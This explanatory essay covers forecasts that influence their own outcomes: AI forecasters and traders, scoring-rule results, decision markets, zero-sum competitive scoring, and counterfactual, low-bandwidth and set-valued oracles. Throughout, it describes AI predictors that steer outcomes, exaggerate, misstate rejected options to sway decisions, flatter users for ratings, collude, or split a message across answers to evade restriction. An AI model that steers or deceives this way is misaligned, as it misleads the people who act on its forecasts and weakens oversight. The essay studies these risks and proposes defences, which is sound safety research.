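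Chatbots that learn from users' ratings have a similar incentive. Krueger and colleagues warn that whenever people's feedback provides the reward, a system can do better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. A chatbot is steering if it persuades a user to rely on its opinion and so gets better ratings for whatever it says later. Flattery, such as praising a bad essay to get a good rating, exploits a preference the user already has.

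If training credits each rating only to the reply just before it, the chatbot gets no direct reward for that persuasion. Training could reward persuasion if the developer adds up ratings over long conversations, or keeps whichever version gets the best ratings over several months. The warning is plausible, but Krueger and colleagues' experiments didn't include a language model, so they provide no estimate of how often this happens.

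### AI forecasters and traders

AI forecasters have recently become good enough that people have reason to act on their predictions. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, 2026). AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

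Their forecasts are also cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Philanthropists had just started a project to end such infections. The system used five minutes and 8 dollars' worth of computing to give a probability of 7%. If donors gave up because of that forecast, they would help make it true. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander suggests that AI safety workers would quickly start using such systems in policy and grant decisions if the systems could forecast AI progress well.

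So far, training seems to give these systems little direct reward for influencing outcomes. According to Mantic, a forecasting company, the most successful approach in tournaments has been to combine an off-the-shelf language model with research tools made for forecasting. As far as Mantic knows, nobody had explicitly trained those models to forecast. Any selection for accuracy would then happen when developers choose the model, prompts and tools. If a company bases those choices on the results of live questions, it could in principle favour systems that influence outcomes, but only if people act on the forecasts before the questions resolve.

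The model that Afifi and colleagues trained on resolved questions had no such opportunity. Its average squared error on new questions was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so few people would have reason to act on the model's forecasts yet.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, removed outcomes from the reward because, they argue, outcomes arrive slowly and a lucky guess can earn as much reward as good reasoning. Instead, another language model grades each stage of the forecaster's work on its searches, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and record-keeping, and gives −1 to a stage with invented facts. On 126 Polymarket questions, one of the resulting forecasters had an average squared error of 0.147, compared with 0.205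 for GPT-5.5 and 0.134 for the market.

With this reward, a forecast gains nothing in training by changing an event, even if the question is still open. The forecaster could still learn to impress the grader, which is a separate problem. The protection also depends on what the grader rewards. Chai and colleagues prove that if the grades equalled the forecaster's expected final score, they would on average push training in the same direction as the final score. Such a grader would therefore reward influence if influence improved the final score.

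Other developers train on live outcomes. Chai and colleagues cite FutureWorld, a training environment that rewards forecasting agents according to what happens in the real world. Because each forecast comes before the event, an agent could earn reward by influencing the outcome if anybody acted on the forecast in between. The developer can prevent this by keeping every forecast private until the question resolves.

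Trading systems need closer checking because they can influence a market without persuading anyone. Turtel and colleagues estimated in a simulation that their model's bets on Polymarket would have returned more than 10%, but simulated bets can't move prices or events. Live trading has begun, and Alexander met one founder who described turning $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months and another who described beating the stock market by 25%. Such profits could come from good forecasts, luck or influence over the outcomes, and we can't tell which from the profits alone.

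Whether training rewards steering also depends on how the developer measures profit. Suppose a trading agent holds 100,000 contracts at 20 cents each, in a thin market where 2,000 dollars moves the price by one cent. Buying another 2,000 dollars' worth raises the recorded value of its holding by about 1,000 dollars, even though the agent has learned nothing about the event. If its reward depends on the current price, training will favour such purchases. If the reward depends on what the contracts finally pay, raising the price earns nothing, and the agent can gain from influence only by changing the event or the source that settles the bet.

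None of these studies tested whether a deployed forecaster has learned to steer. There is good reason to expect that training a forecaster only on resolved questions does not directly reward steering. If a forecaster learns from live results, or developers select it based on them, whether steering is rewarded depends on the details of the training pipeline.

### What to establish about a training pipeline

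Developers' records of how they trained and selected a system can settle most of those details, but not how the finished model generalises. To help check that, a tester could use a version of the coin example. The tester would tell the model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time if nobody publishes a forecast, and that publishing a forecast changes the chance to 60% plus a fifth of the forecast. The tester would then ask for an accurate forecast to publish. An answer of 70% would suggest that the model ignored the forecast's influence, 75% that it allowed for the influence correctly, and 83.3% that it exploited the influence to get the lowest expected loss.

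A single puzzle is weak evidence, because a model may handle an obvious test differently from its normal work. An auditor should vary the numbers and also hide the same structure in realistic questions about banks or elections. The full checklist is as follows:

1. Did every training question resolve before the model answered it? If so, those answers couldn't have changed the outcomes.
2. If not, who saw the answers before the outcomes arrived? Include traders, the developer's own staff and other AI systems.
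3. What does the reward measure? It may be the event itself, a published record of it, a market price, a user's rating or a grader's opinion. Find out whether the model's output can change that measurement, as somebody changed the map of Myrnohrad.
4. Does training credit an answer only with its own score, or also with the scores of later answers? If the developer set the system to ignore later scores, test whether it really does.
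5. Who or what chooses between versions of the system? Record how many candidates there were, how often the choice took place, and whether it used live results. Include automatic tuning as well as decisions by staff.
6. Do data that earlier forecasts influenced go back into training? If so, retraining may lower the loss partly by steering, even though nobody aimed for that.
7. Does the system compare possible answers by the score it expects each to get?
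8. What can it do besides answer? A system that can trade, publish or contact people has more ways to change an outcome.
9. Does the whole training process pass the two-target test, including the step that chooses between versions? Krueger and colleagues' learners passed when they trained alone and often failed once that step was added.

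## Scoring forecasts that influence outcomes

If a predictor's training rewards steering, the developer might try to fix this with a better scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, examined how far this can work. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, meaning the forecaster still believes it after announcing it. They assume that the forecaster, human or AI, wants the best expected score and knows the response function, but that the person who sets the scoring rule doesn't know it.

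### Why honest forecasts lose

Suppose an event has probability 0.42 + 0.3p when the forecast is p. The only honest forecast is 0.6, because it makes the event's probability 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.6. The expected squared error is the squared difference between the forecast and the event's probability, plus the variance of the outcome.

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Loss from error | Loss from uncertainty | Total loss |
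|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.2400 |
| 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.0028 | 0.2350 | 0.2378 |
| 75% | 64.5% | 0.0110 | 0.2290 | 0.2400 |

The best-scoring forecast is 67.5%, which is wrong by more than five points. It scores only about 1% better than the honest forecast, but a forecaster that only maximizes its score will choose it. Even a forecast of 75% scores as well as the honest one.

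A small exaggeration pays because its cost grows with the square of the error, while the fall in uncertainty is proportional to the exaggeration. At an honest forecast p, squared error falls at a rate of

R′(p) × (2p − 1),

where R′ is the slope of the response function. Here that is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The rate is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the event, or if the honest forecast happens to be 50%. Other smooth, strictly proper rules (those under which honesty is the only best report when forecasts have no influence) replace 2p − 1 with some other function that is zero for at most one forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore prove that if we draw a smooth response function at random from a broad class, there is no chance that the best-scoring forecast is honest, unless that forecast gives some outcome a probability of zero.

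They also prove that every strictly proper rule fails for some response function, even one with a single fixed point and a slope below 1. The proof has three steps, shown here for squared error and an honest forecast of 60%.

1. Imagine that every forecast comes exactly true, so every forecast is honest. A strictly proper rule can't give all of them the same expected score. A forecast of 60% has an expected loss of 0.24, and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.09.
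2. Weaken the influence a little, so that the event's probability ends up nine tenths of the way from 60% to the forecast. Only 60% is honest now, because announcing 90% leads to 87%.
3. This small change in the probability changes the expected score only a little. The forecast of 90% now has a loss of 0.114, which is still far better than 0.24.

### The bank run again

In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank run, a newspaper's AI predicts whether depositors will rush to withdraw their money. If it announces p, the probability of a run is

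p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each be correct once announced. Their expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so a forecaster that had to be honest would avoid 60% but have no preference between 10% and 90%, even though a run is unlikely after the first forecast and likely after the second.

A forecaster that is free to exaggerate scores better by causing a run than by preserving calm, even though the scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike. If it announces 100%, the probability of a run is 94.6% and its expected loss is only 0.054. The best low forecast is about 3%, which has an expected loss of 0.078 because the true risk is then about 8%. With a slightly different response function, calm might give the lower loss.

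### How wrong the best-scoring forecast can be

Let L be the steepest slope of the response function. For a yes-or-no event and squared error, Oesterheld and colleagues' bounds on the best-scoring forecast p come to

error ≤ L × |p − 1/2|, and distance from the honest forecast ≤ L/(1 − L) × |p − 1/2|.

The distance bound applies only if L is below 1. In the 60% example, both bounds are exact. The error is 0.3 × 0.175, or 5.25 points, and dividing that by 0.7 gives the distance of 7.5 points. Somebody who knew only that the slope was at most 0.3 could conclude that the forecast was wrong by at most 15 points. That guarantee is weak, but for straight-line responses with slopes up to 0.5, some simulated cases were as bad as the bounds allow. At a slope of 0.5, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by 25 points.

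The log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, limits the error to about 0.22 × L. In the 60% example, the best forecast under this rule is about 66.6%, which gives the event a probability of 62.0%. The log score also discourages forecasts of 0 or 100%, because a forecaster that gives one and is wrong gets an infinitely bad score. Under squared error, such forecasts are often optimal even when the event remains uncertain. This is a good reason to prefer the log score for rare disasters, since people may treat a risk of zero very differently from a risk of 2%.

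To see how large the errors are with more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five. They dropped 52 that took too long to solve. In the other 948, the best-scoring forecast under squared error was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities in straight-line distance. Shifting seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives an error of about this size. The error was above 0.076 in half the cases and above 0.138 in a quarter.

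The error depended somewhat more on how far the honest forecast was from an even 20% for each outcome than on how strong the influence was. A forecaster therefore has more to gain from exaggerating when one outcome is already likely. The averages aren't estimates for real forecasters, because the response functions were random and mostly strong. In the direction of greatest influence, outcomes moved on average more than half as far as the forecast did, and few public forecasts have that much effect.

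### A rule that nearly works for yes-or-no events

For yes-or-no events, some proper rules keep the error as small as the designer likes, provided the designer knows a limit on the slope L. They use exponential functions. One version gives the forecaster a score of

e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p),

where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, K is a number the designer chooses, and higher scores are better. When forecasts have influence, the best one is wrong by R′/K. With K = 30, the forecaster in the 60% example announces 61.4%, and the event has a probability of 60.4%.

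The drawback is that the penalty for an error of a given size varies enormously with the true probability. With K = 30, it is about 150 times as large at two thirds as at one half, and 3.3 million times as large at 75% as at 25%. Nobody could pay a human expert on such a scale, and an AI trained with this rule would have almost no reason to learn to tell a 20% risk from a 30% one. Doubling K would halve the permitted error but raise the ratio of 3.3 million to more than ten trillion.

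Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any proper rule with a similar guarantee, the ratio between the highest and lowest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. This holds even for probabilities between 25% and 75%, so forecasts close to certainty don't cause it.

Under the exponential rule, the forecaster also prefers some fixed points to others. In the bank example, if y = 1 means a run, the forecaster will choose the fixed point near 90%. If the designer relabels the outcomes so that y = 1 means no run, the forecaster will announce a run risk of about 8%, and the true risk will be about 9%. Here the designer can use the rule's bias to make a run less likely, but this requires knowing in advance which extreme is better, and both may be bad.

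### Three or more outcomes

Even this impractical solution fails when there are more than two outcomes. A forecaster predicting two outcomes can lie only by raising or lowering one probability, but with three it can also misstate the relative probabilities of two outcomes to make the third more likely.

In an invented election, the incumbent has a 60% chance of winning and two challengers, B and C, have 20% each. Some voters dislike B and turn out for the incumbent if B looks strong. Each percentage point that the forecast moves from C to B therefore raises the incumbent's chance by 0.3 points and lowers each challenger's by 0.15.

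| | Incumbent | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Forecast with the best squared-error score | 61.9% | 25.5% | 12.6% |
| True chances after that forecast | 61.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

The forecaster has lied about the challengers because the lie makes the incumbent more likely to win. The forecast for the incumbent is exactly right, so anyone who checked only that number would miss the lie.

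Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can keep such errors below a certain size for every response function whose slope stays within a given limit. For any rule, we can draw curves through honest forecasts with equal expected scores, like contour lines on a map. These curves can't bend sharply everywhere, so some stretch is nearly straight. Moving the forecast along that stretch lowers the forecaster's expected score only slightly, and some response function always makes up for this loss by shifting the outcomes toward a higher contour.

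The theorem rules out perfect accuracy but might still allow useful accuracy. When influence is weak, the error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is only about 0.013 × L, far below the typical errors in the simulation. It is unknown whether any practical rule comes close to that limit.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore suggest no longer aiming for the best expected score. Procedures such as retraining, which adjust the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed, lead to honest forecasts under suitable conditions. A prediction market also produces nearly honest forecasts when each trader has little weight, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome. Such procedures may still settle on a bad fixed point, but not because it scored well.

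### Auditing the forecaster

Another option is to punish dishonesty directly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds an audit whose expected cost rises with the gap between the forecast and p₀, the probability the event would have had without any influence. If the final probability is a weighted average of the forecast, with weight α, and p₀, then under squared error the best forecast is

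p₀ + α(2p₀ − 1)/(c + 2 − 4α),

where c measures the severity of the audit. (The formula requires c + 2 − 4α to be positive, and the forecast stops at 0 or 100%.)

The 60% example fits this model, with p₀ = 0.6 and α = 0.3. The forecaster announces 67.5% without an audit, 63.3% if c is 1, and 60.6% if c is 10. No finite penalty brings the forecast down to 60%, because a tiny exaggeration has almost no chance of failing the audit but still improves the score.

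Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a flat fee instead of by score, like a salaried analyst whose employer occasionally inspects the working papers. The forecaster then gains nothing by exaggerating and risks failing the audit, so reporting p₀ is best.

However, an auditor would need a good estimate of p₀, and an organisation that had one would have less need for a forecaster. Chan also concedes that it is unclear how an audit would penalise an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from an AI's reward in training, but would need an estimate of p₀ for every question audited.

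The audit may also reward the wrong forecast. In Chan's other model, confident forecasts pull the probability back toward 50%, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because the race looks won. Suppose a candidate has a 90% chance if nobody publishes a forecast. The audit rewards a forecast of 90%, but publishing it cuts the chance to about 64%. A forecast of about 78% would match the candidate's chance after publication, but a forecaster who published it would risk failing the audit. To reward forecasts that match the chance after publication, the auditor has to know the response function as well as p₀.

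### Forecasts for each possible action

Forecasts often influence outcomes because somebody acts on them. If they influence outcomes only in this way, a decision-maker can ask for a forecast of what would happen after each available action. Once an action is fixed, the forecast for it can't change the result.

Hudson gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and 20% with it. No forecast is correct for these patients, because a forecast of 90% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leaves the risk at 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the care, so the best-scoring forecast leaves these patients with the higher risk of death. Its expected loss is 0.13,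 compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast that triggers the care.

Suppose the unit instead asks for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without. An honest forecaster gives 20% with the extra care and 90% without it, so the unit provides the care, and the expected loss is 0.16. A dishonest forecaster gives 95% and 90%, which makes the extra care seem useless, so the unit withholds it. Only the forecast for the option the unit chose can be checked. That forecast, 90%, was accurate, so the expected loss falls to 0.09.

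Othman and Sandholm first described this problem in 2010, in an example that Hudson retells. A decision-maker has two options, A with a 50% chance of success and B with a 25% chance, and always takes the one with the better forecast. The forecaster receives a log score for whichever option the decision-maker takes.

- If the forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A, and the expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693.
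- If the forecaster says that A has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes B. The forecast for B is honest, so the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

Lying raises the forecaster's score because B's failure is easier to predict than A's result. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric rule, one that treats all actions and outcomes alike, can guarantee that a single forecaster will always lead the decision-maker to the best option.

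Traders in a prediction market can also gain by misreporting when their forecasts guide a decision. Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999, with one prediction market for each action and no payout in the markets for actions not taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) consider a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecasts are a two-thirds chance of profit for solar and 40% for wind. The last trader agrees with the wind forecast but knows that solar's chance is only one third. If this trader corrects the solar forecast, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind forecast was already right. If the trader also falsely lowers the wind forecast to zero, the company chooses solar, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

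### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues show that a decision-maker can restore the forecaster's incentive to be honest by choosing actions at random. The decision-maker gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the chosen action. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one exam question per student. If any question might be marked, and the less likely ones count for proportionally more, students have a reason to prepare for all of them.

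Suppose the intensive care unit follows the better-looking forecast 95% of the time. It takes the other action only 5% of the time, but the score is then multiplied by 20, which cancels out the action's rarity. The expected loss is therefore the sum of the losses on both forecasts: 0.25 for the honest pair and about 0.81 for the pair of 95% and 90%. The forecaster can't avoid being scored on the forecast for care by discouraging the unit from providing it.

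But one patient in twenty doesn't get the extra care, which causes 3.5 additional deaths per 100 patients of this type. Cutting the random share to 1% reduces the additional deaths to 0.7 per 100. The forecast without care is then tested only once per 100 patients, with a weight of 100, so the scores become very noisy. Hudson adds that an AI would need more and more training data as the chance of testing an action shrank, and that people often can't credibly promise to take a terrible action if it is randomly selected. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't avoid this problem, because its incentives are strict only if every action has some chance of being chosen.

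They also consider asking an expert to recommend an action and paying the expert according to the result. For example, the unit could pay for each survivor, and would never need to choose at random. This works when the decision-maker can put a value on every outcome, which is often hard. Paying for results also gives the expert a stake in the outcome, which people who want an AI that only predicts are trying to avoid.

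### Making forecasters compete

Hudson gets around Othman and Sandholm's result by scoring two or more forecasters against each other. Each forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, y) − the average of s(pⱼ, y) over the other forecasters j.

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike, pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the action taken, and y is the outcome. The scores add up to zero, so an outcome that is easy to predict helps a forecaster's rivals as much as it helps the forecaster. If forecasters disagree about an action, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast, and then takes the action that looks best.

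The proof covers equilibria, in which no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. It assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities for every action. Othman and Sandholm's two options show how it works with the log score.

1. An honest forecaster never has a negative expected score, because no rival can beat the true probabilities under a proper rule. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium everyone expects exactly zero.
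2. Suppose both forecasters claim that B has a 60% chance, so the decision-maker takes B. One of them could switch to the true 25%. The other's claim would still get B chosen, and the honest forecaster would gain about 0.25. Overstating a bad option is therefore not an equilibrium.
3. Suppose both claim that A has only a 20% chance, so the decision-maker again takes B. One of them could switch to the true 50%. The decision-maker would believe this more favourable forecast and take A, and the honest forecaster would gain about 0.22. Understating the best option isn't an equilibrium either.

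In every equilibrium, then, the decision-maker takes the best action, and the forecasts for it are honest. Nothing has to be left to chance.

Forecasts for rejected actions are less reliable. A forecaster has no strong reason to be accurate about B, though also no reason to lie. If one forecaster said that B had a 1% chance, the other could gain by claiming 51%, which would get B chosen and let the second forecaster win by a wide margin. This possibility limits how inaccurate the forecasts can be, but in the example both forecasters could put B anywhere from about 8% to just under 50% without giving the other a way to gain. A decision-maker who wants accurate forecasts for several actions can choose at random among them and, unlike in Chen and colleagues' method, can leave out disastrous actions.

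Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with these properties must be zero-sum, apart from an added term that a forecaster's own forecasts can't affect. Incentives for honesty of this kind are therefore unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The result doesn't cover rules that treat outcomes differently, such as rules that pay forecasters for survivors.

The decision-maker doesn't have to believe the more favourable forecast, which can be hard to do when the other forecaster predicts a disaster. With two forecasters, averaging their forecasts also works if the decision-maker maximises expected value. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to move the average far enough to expose the others. In an earlier version of the work, Hudson shows that occasionally leaving a random forecaster out of the average solves this problem. The decision-maker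 can also pick an action on which the forecasters disagree whenever there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for all actions, but the slightest random error then determines the choice.

### A test with eight actions

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences usually chose actions that looked good. Hudson deliberately trained the forecasting model to steer the decision by including each forecast's effect on that decision in the gradient.

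Without a remedy, the model became very accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because it had influenced the decision-maker to choose predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. A developer who checked accuracy only on the actions taken would have preferred the model without a remedy. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all actions and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

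Hudson tried two versions of the competition, and both prevented steering about equally well. One trained the model against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. The other used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. The dropout version reduced the steering faster and further than stopping gradient descent from accounting for the decision. The frozen copy did no better than this simpler method because the two produce nearly the same updates.

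That comparison limits what we can conclude from the experiments. Ordinary training already amounts to the simpler remedy. Zero-sum scoring would be more useful against steering that comes from selection between models or from how a model generalises, but the experiments didn't test either case. In comments on *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson doubts that training only on events the forecasts can't affect will produce incentives that generalise as developers want. His doubt is a reasonable argument for trying zero-sum scoring, but it isn't evidence that zero-sum scoring generalises better.

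By the same reasoning, developers who choose between models using live results can easily guard against exaggeration by scoring the candidates on the same events, because separate tests favour models that exaggerate. In the 60% example, suppose one model always forecasts 60% and another always forecasts 67.5%. If both forecast every event and the developer publishes only one of the two forecasts, the 60% model has the lower expected loss whichever one the developer publishes.

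### When the assumptions fail

The assumption that forecasters share the same information matters most. Suppose one forecaster knows the true chances of A and B, while the other mistakenly believes, and reports, that B has a 1% chance. If the informed forecaster is honest, the decision-maker takes A and both score zero. If it claims that B has a 51% chance, the decision-maker takes B and the informed forecaster gains about 0.46. The threat that deters extreme lies therefore also rewards a forecaster for steering decisions toward options its rival misjudges.

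Hudson calls this an open problem but considers it less serious when both forecasts come from one model. The dropout experiment supports that view for small differences. But two copies of one model will also share its mistakes, which competition between them can't expose. If a hospital used models from two different companies, the forecasts would be more independent, but each model would have more opportunities to exploit gaps in the other's knowledge.

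Collusion is a less obvious danger because forecasters can't all gain when their scores add up to zero, but they don't lose by lying together either. If both forecasters say that extra care is useless, each scores zero, just as if both had been honest. Either could score higher by deviating, so training should normally discourage collusion. It might persist if the forecasters are copies that always answer alike, or if they have some other reason to want the care withheld. Zero-sum scoring removes the reward for steering the outcome but doesn't penalise a forecaster that steers it for its own purposes.

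The actions also have to be described in enough detail. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about several restaurants but not about what to order at each one. A forecaster could predict that the diner won't enjoy a restaurant, which might lead the diner to order something cheap there and so make the prediction come true.

Competition between forecasters doesn't always protect against this kind of influence. Suppose the true probability of an event is 60%. One forecaster says 60%, and its rival says 70%, which moves the true probability some fraction of the way from 60% to 70%. If the fraction is 0.3, the probability becomes 63%, and the 60% forecast is closer. If the fraction is 0.8, the probability becomes 68%, and the 70% forecast is closer. A forecaster can therefore beat an honest rival by misreporting if its forecast moves the probability more than half of the way toward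 itself.

More detailed descriptions reduce this influence but increase the number of actions. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can avoid asking for a forecast for each one by dividing the actions into two halves, asking for forecasts about choosing from each half, keeping the better half and repeating. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 actions. The decision-maker can also ask a separate forecaster which action they will end up choosing, then compare that action with all the others as a group.

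A hospital can list its treatments in this way because it decides which one to give. A newspaper that publishes the risk of a bank run can't do the same, because the outcome depends on what thousands of depositors do after reading the forecast.

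## Asking questions that leave the predictor less room to steer

If a newspaper can't ask for a forecast of each thing its readers might do, it can instead change which forecasts count towards the score, what form an answer takes, or how the developer trains the system.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a reward only when its answer can't have influenced anything. For a newspaper whose AI forecasts bank runs, it would work like this:

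1. The AI gives its probability of a run this week.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Suppose this happens 1% of the time.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the AI's turn ends with a reward of zero. Only then does the newspaper see the forecast and publish it.
4. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits to see whether a run happens and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule.

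Let q₀ be the chance of a run when nobody reads a forecast. If the reward is 1 minus the squared error, a forecast p has an expected reward of

0.01 × [1 − (p − q₀)² − q₀(1 − q₀)] + 0.99 × 0.

The forecast can't change q₀, because q₀ describes only the weeks in which nobody reads the forecast. The AI can therefore affect only (p − q₀)², and its best answer is p = q₀, the probability of a run given that nobody reads the forecast.

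Suppose q₀ is 20%. In the earlier version of the bank run, announcing 100% nearly guaranteed a run and had an expected loss of 0.054. In an erased week, the same forecast has no effect on depositors, so its expected loss is 0.80, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast of 20%. The AI also wouldn't gain by persuading its readers to help it, because it gets no reward in any week when somebody reads its answer.

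The best answer is the same whether the newspaper erases 1% of forecasts or 50%, but the rate determines how much the AI can learn. If the newspaper covers 200 banks, it gets 10,400 forecasts a year and, at a 1% rate, scores about 104 of them. Afifi and colleagues trained their forecaster on 2,113 resolved questions, and the newspaper would need about 20 years to score as many.

The banks also affect one another. If the newspaper erases the forecast for one bank but publishes the other 199, the published forecasts could start a panic that spreads to that bank, and the AI might gain by causing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow a single erasure to cover many questions, which would solve this problem. The newspaper would then erase a whole week's forecasts about once every two years, and all 200 scores from that week would reflect the same economic conditions.

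A developer could ease the shortage by training the AI on resolved questions first. A higher erasure rate would also help, but then more people would go without a forecast they need. The intensive care patients in the earlier example have a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If they get that care only when a forecast prompts it, erasing 1% of forecasts causes 0.7 additional deaths per 100 patients.

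The method also works only if the erased rounds provide useful information. An oracle asked whether a treatment will work learns nothing from an erased round unless somebody gives the treatment anyway. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might account for this and predict what happens after people read the second one's answer. Erasing the newspaper's forecast could cause a similar problem, because depositors who are used to a weekly forecast may take a missing one as bad news.

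### An answer about a world the reader is not in

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, because reading the answer makes that premise false. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a world other than the actual one.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment illustrates the problem. They trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only erased rounds, and its error in those rounds fell to zero. But when people read a prediction, it also affected the company's profits. A company that would have earned 20 therefore earned 26, and further training would not have corrected the resulting error.

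How much this matters depends on what the reader wants to know. For the lender whose borrowers default with probability 0.08 + 0.5 × s, a counterfactual oracle would report 8%, the figure the auditor was missing. But 12% of the borrowers would default if the lender used that figure to set its interest rates. The lender can use the 8% as a warning or a baseline, but not as a forecast of its own losses.

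### Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. The answers are meant to be too short for the oracle to persuade anyone to release it. The designers must also reward each answer separately, or the oracle could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking answers. For example, if they trust messages of up to 5 bits (32 possible answers), they can't safely choose among 1,024 answers by asking two oracles for 5 bits each, unless they can check and score the first half before asking for the second.

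Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers doesn't stop a single answer from changing the outcome. If the question is whether a bank will fail, "yes" could be enough to start a run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where reading the answer wouldn't change which answer is best. This rules out many of the questions where steering is a concern.

### Answering with a range

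Heitzig doesn't want to remove a forecast's influence, since people consult an oracle so they can act on what they learn. He worries that when several answers would each come true, a capable system could choose among them to get outcomes it prefers.

In his example, a start-up founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. Answers of 10%, 80% and 90% would each match the company's actual chance of success once people had read them. The 80% answer is precarious, because a slightly lower answer would push the actual chance below that answer, and a slightly higher one would push it above. By choosing which number to give, the oracle influences whether the company succeeds, although the founder only asked for a forecast.

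Heitzig suggests reporting a set of probabilities instead. He assumes that readers may narrow the set down and act on any part of it, and he requires the set to contain exactly the probabilities that could result. Requiring only that the true chance fall inside the set once people have heard it would be too weak, because the set from 0 to 100% always passes, and so do 10% alone and 90% alone.

Several sets may meet this condition, and the oracle must report the smallest. It can find that set by starting from the case where it gives no answer. In Heitzig's worked example, the company has a 40% chance of success in that case.

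1. Put 40% in the set.
2. Work out what would happen if people acted on each possible selection from the set, and add the results. Acting on 40% leads to a 31% chance, so the set is now 40% and 31%.
3. Repeat with the larger set. Acting on 31% leads to about 23%, and acting on both numbers together leads to about 27%.
4. Stop when no selection leads to anything new. Also include any value that the results approach without reaching.

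Every other set that meets the condition contains this one, so the oracle has no choice to make. Heitzig's proof uses the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which requires only that enlarging a set never removes possible reactions. The response function therefore doesn't have to be continuous, as it does in the fixed-point argument from 1954.

For the founder, the smallest set is everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. Such an answer is hard to use, so Heitzig also considers restricting the oracle to unbroken intervals. If a higher forecast never lowers the outcome and the response is continuous, the smallest interval usually runs from the no-information baseline to the equilibrium that someone would reach by asking repeatedly and acting on each answer. The founder's chance would fall from 40% to 31%, 23%, 17% and so on towards 10%, so her interval is 10% to 40%.

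The theorem also assumes that hearing a range never causes a reaction beyond the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The founder's example breaks this assumption because uncertainty pulls the company's chance of success back towards 40%. The smallest interval is still 10% to 40%, however, and if the oracle announces it, the chance of success falls inside it, at about 22%.

### When the range is too wide

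The interval starts at the baseline and goes to whichever equilibrium lies in that direction, so a small change in the baseline can change the interval greatly. If the founder's chance without a forecast were 78%, just below the precarious 80%, the interval would be 10% to 78%, but if it were 82%, the interval would be 82% to 90%. Her prospects really do divide at 80%, but an oracle that knows the baseline only to within a few points can't tell which range to give.

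Self-defeating forecasts can widen the interval. In the traffic-jam example, forecasts below 50% fill the road and all others empty it. Whatever the baseline, the method soon adds both 0 and 100%, so the smallest interval covers every possible answer. This interval is correct, since no narrower range would still hold once announced, but it doesn't help a driver choose a road.

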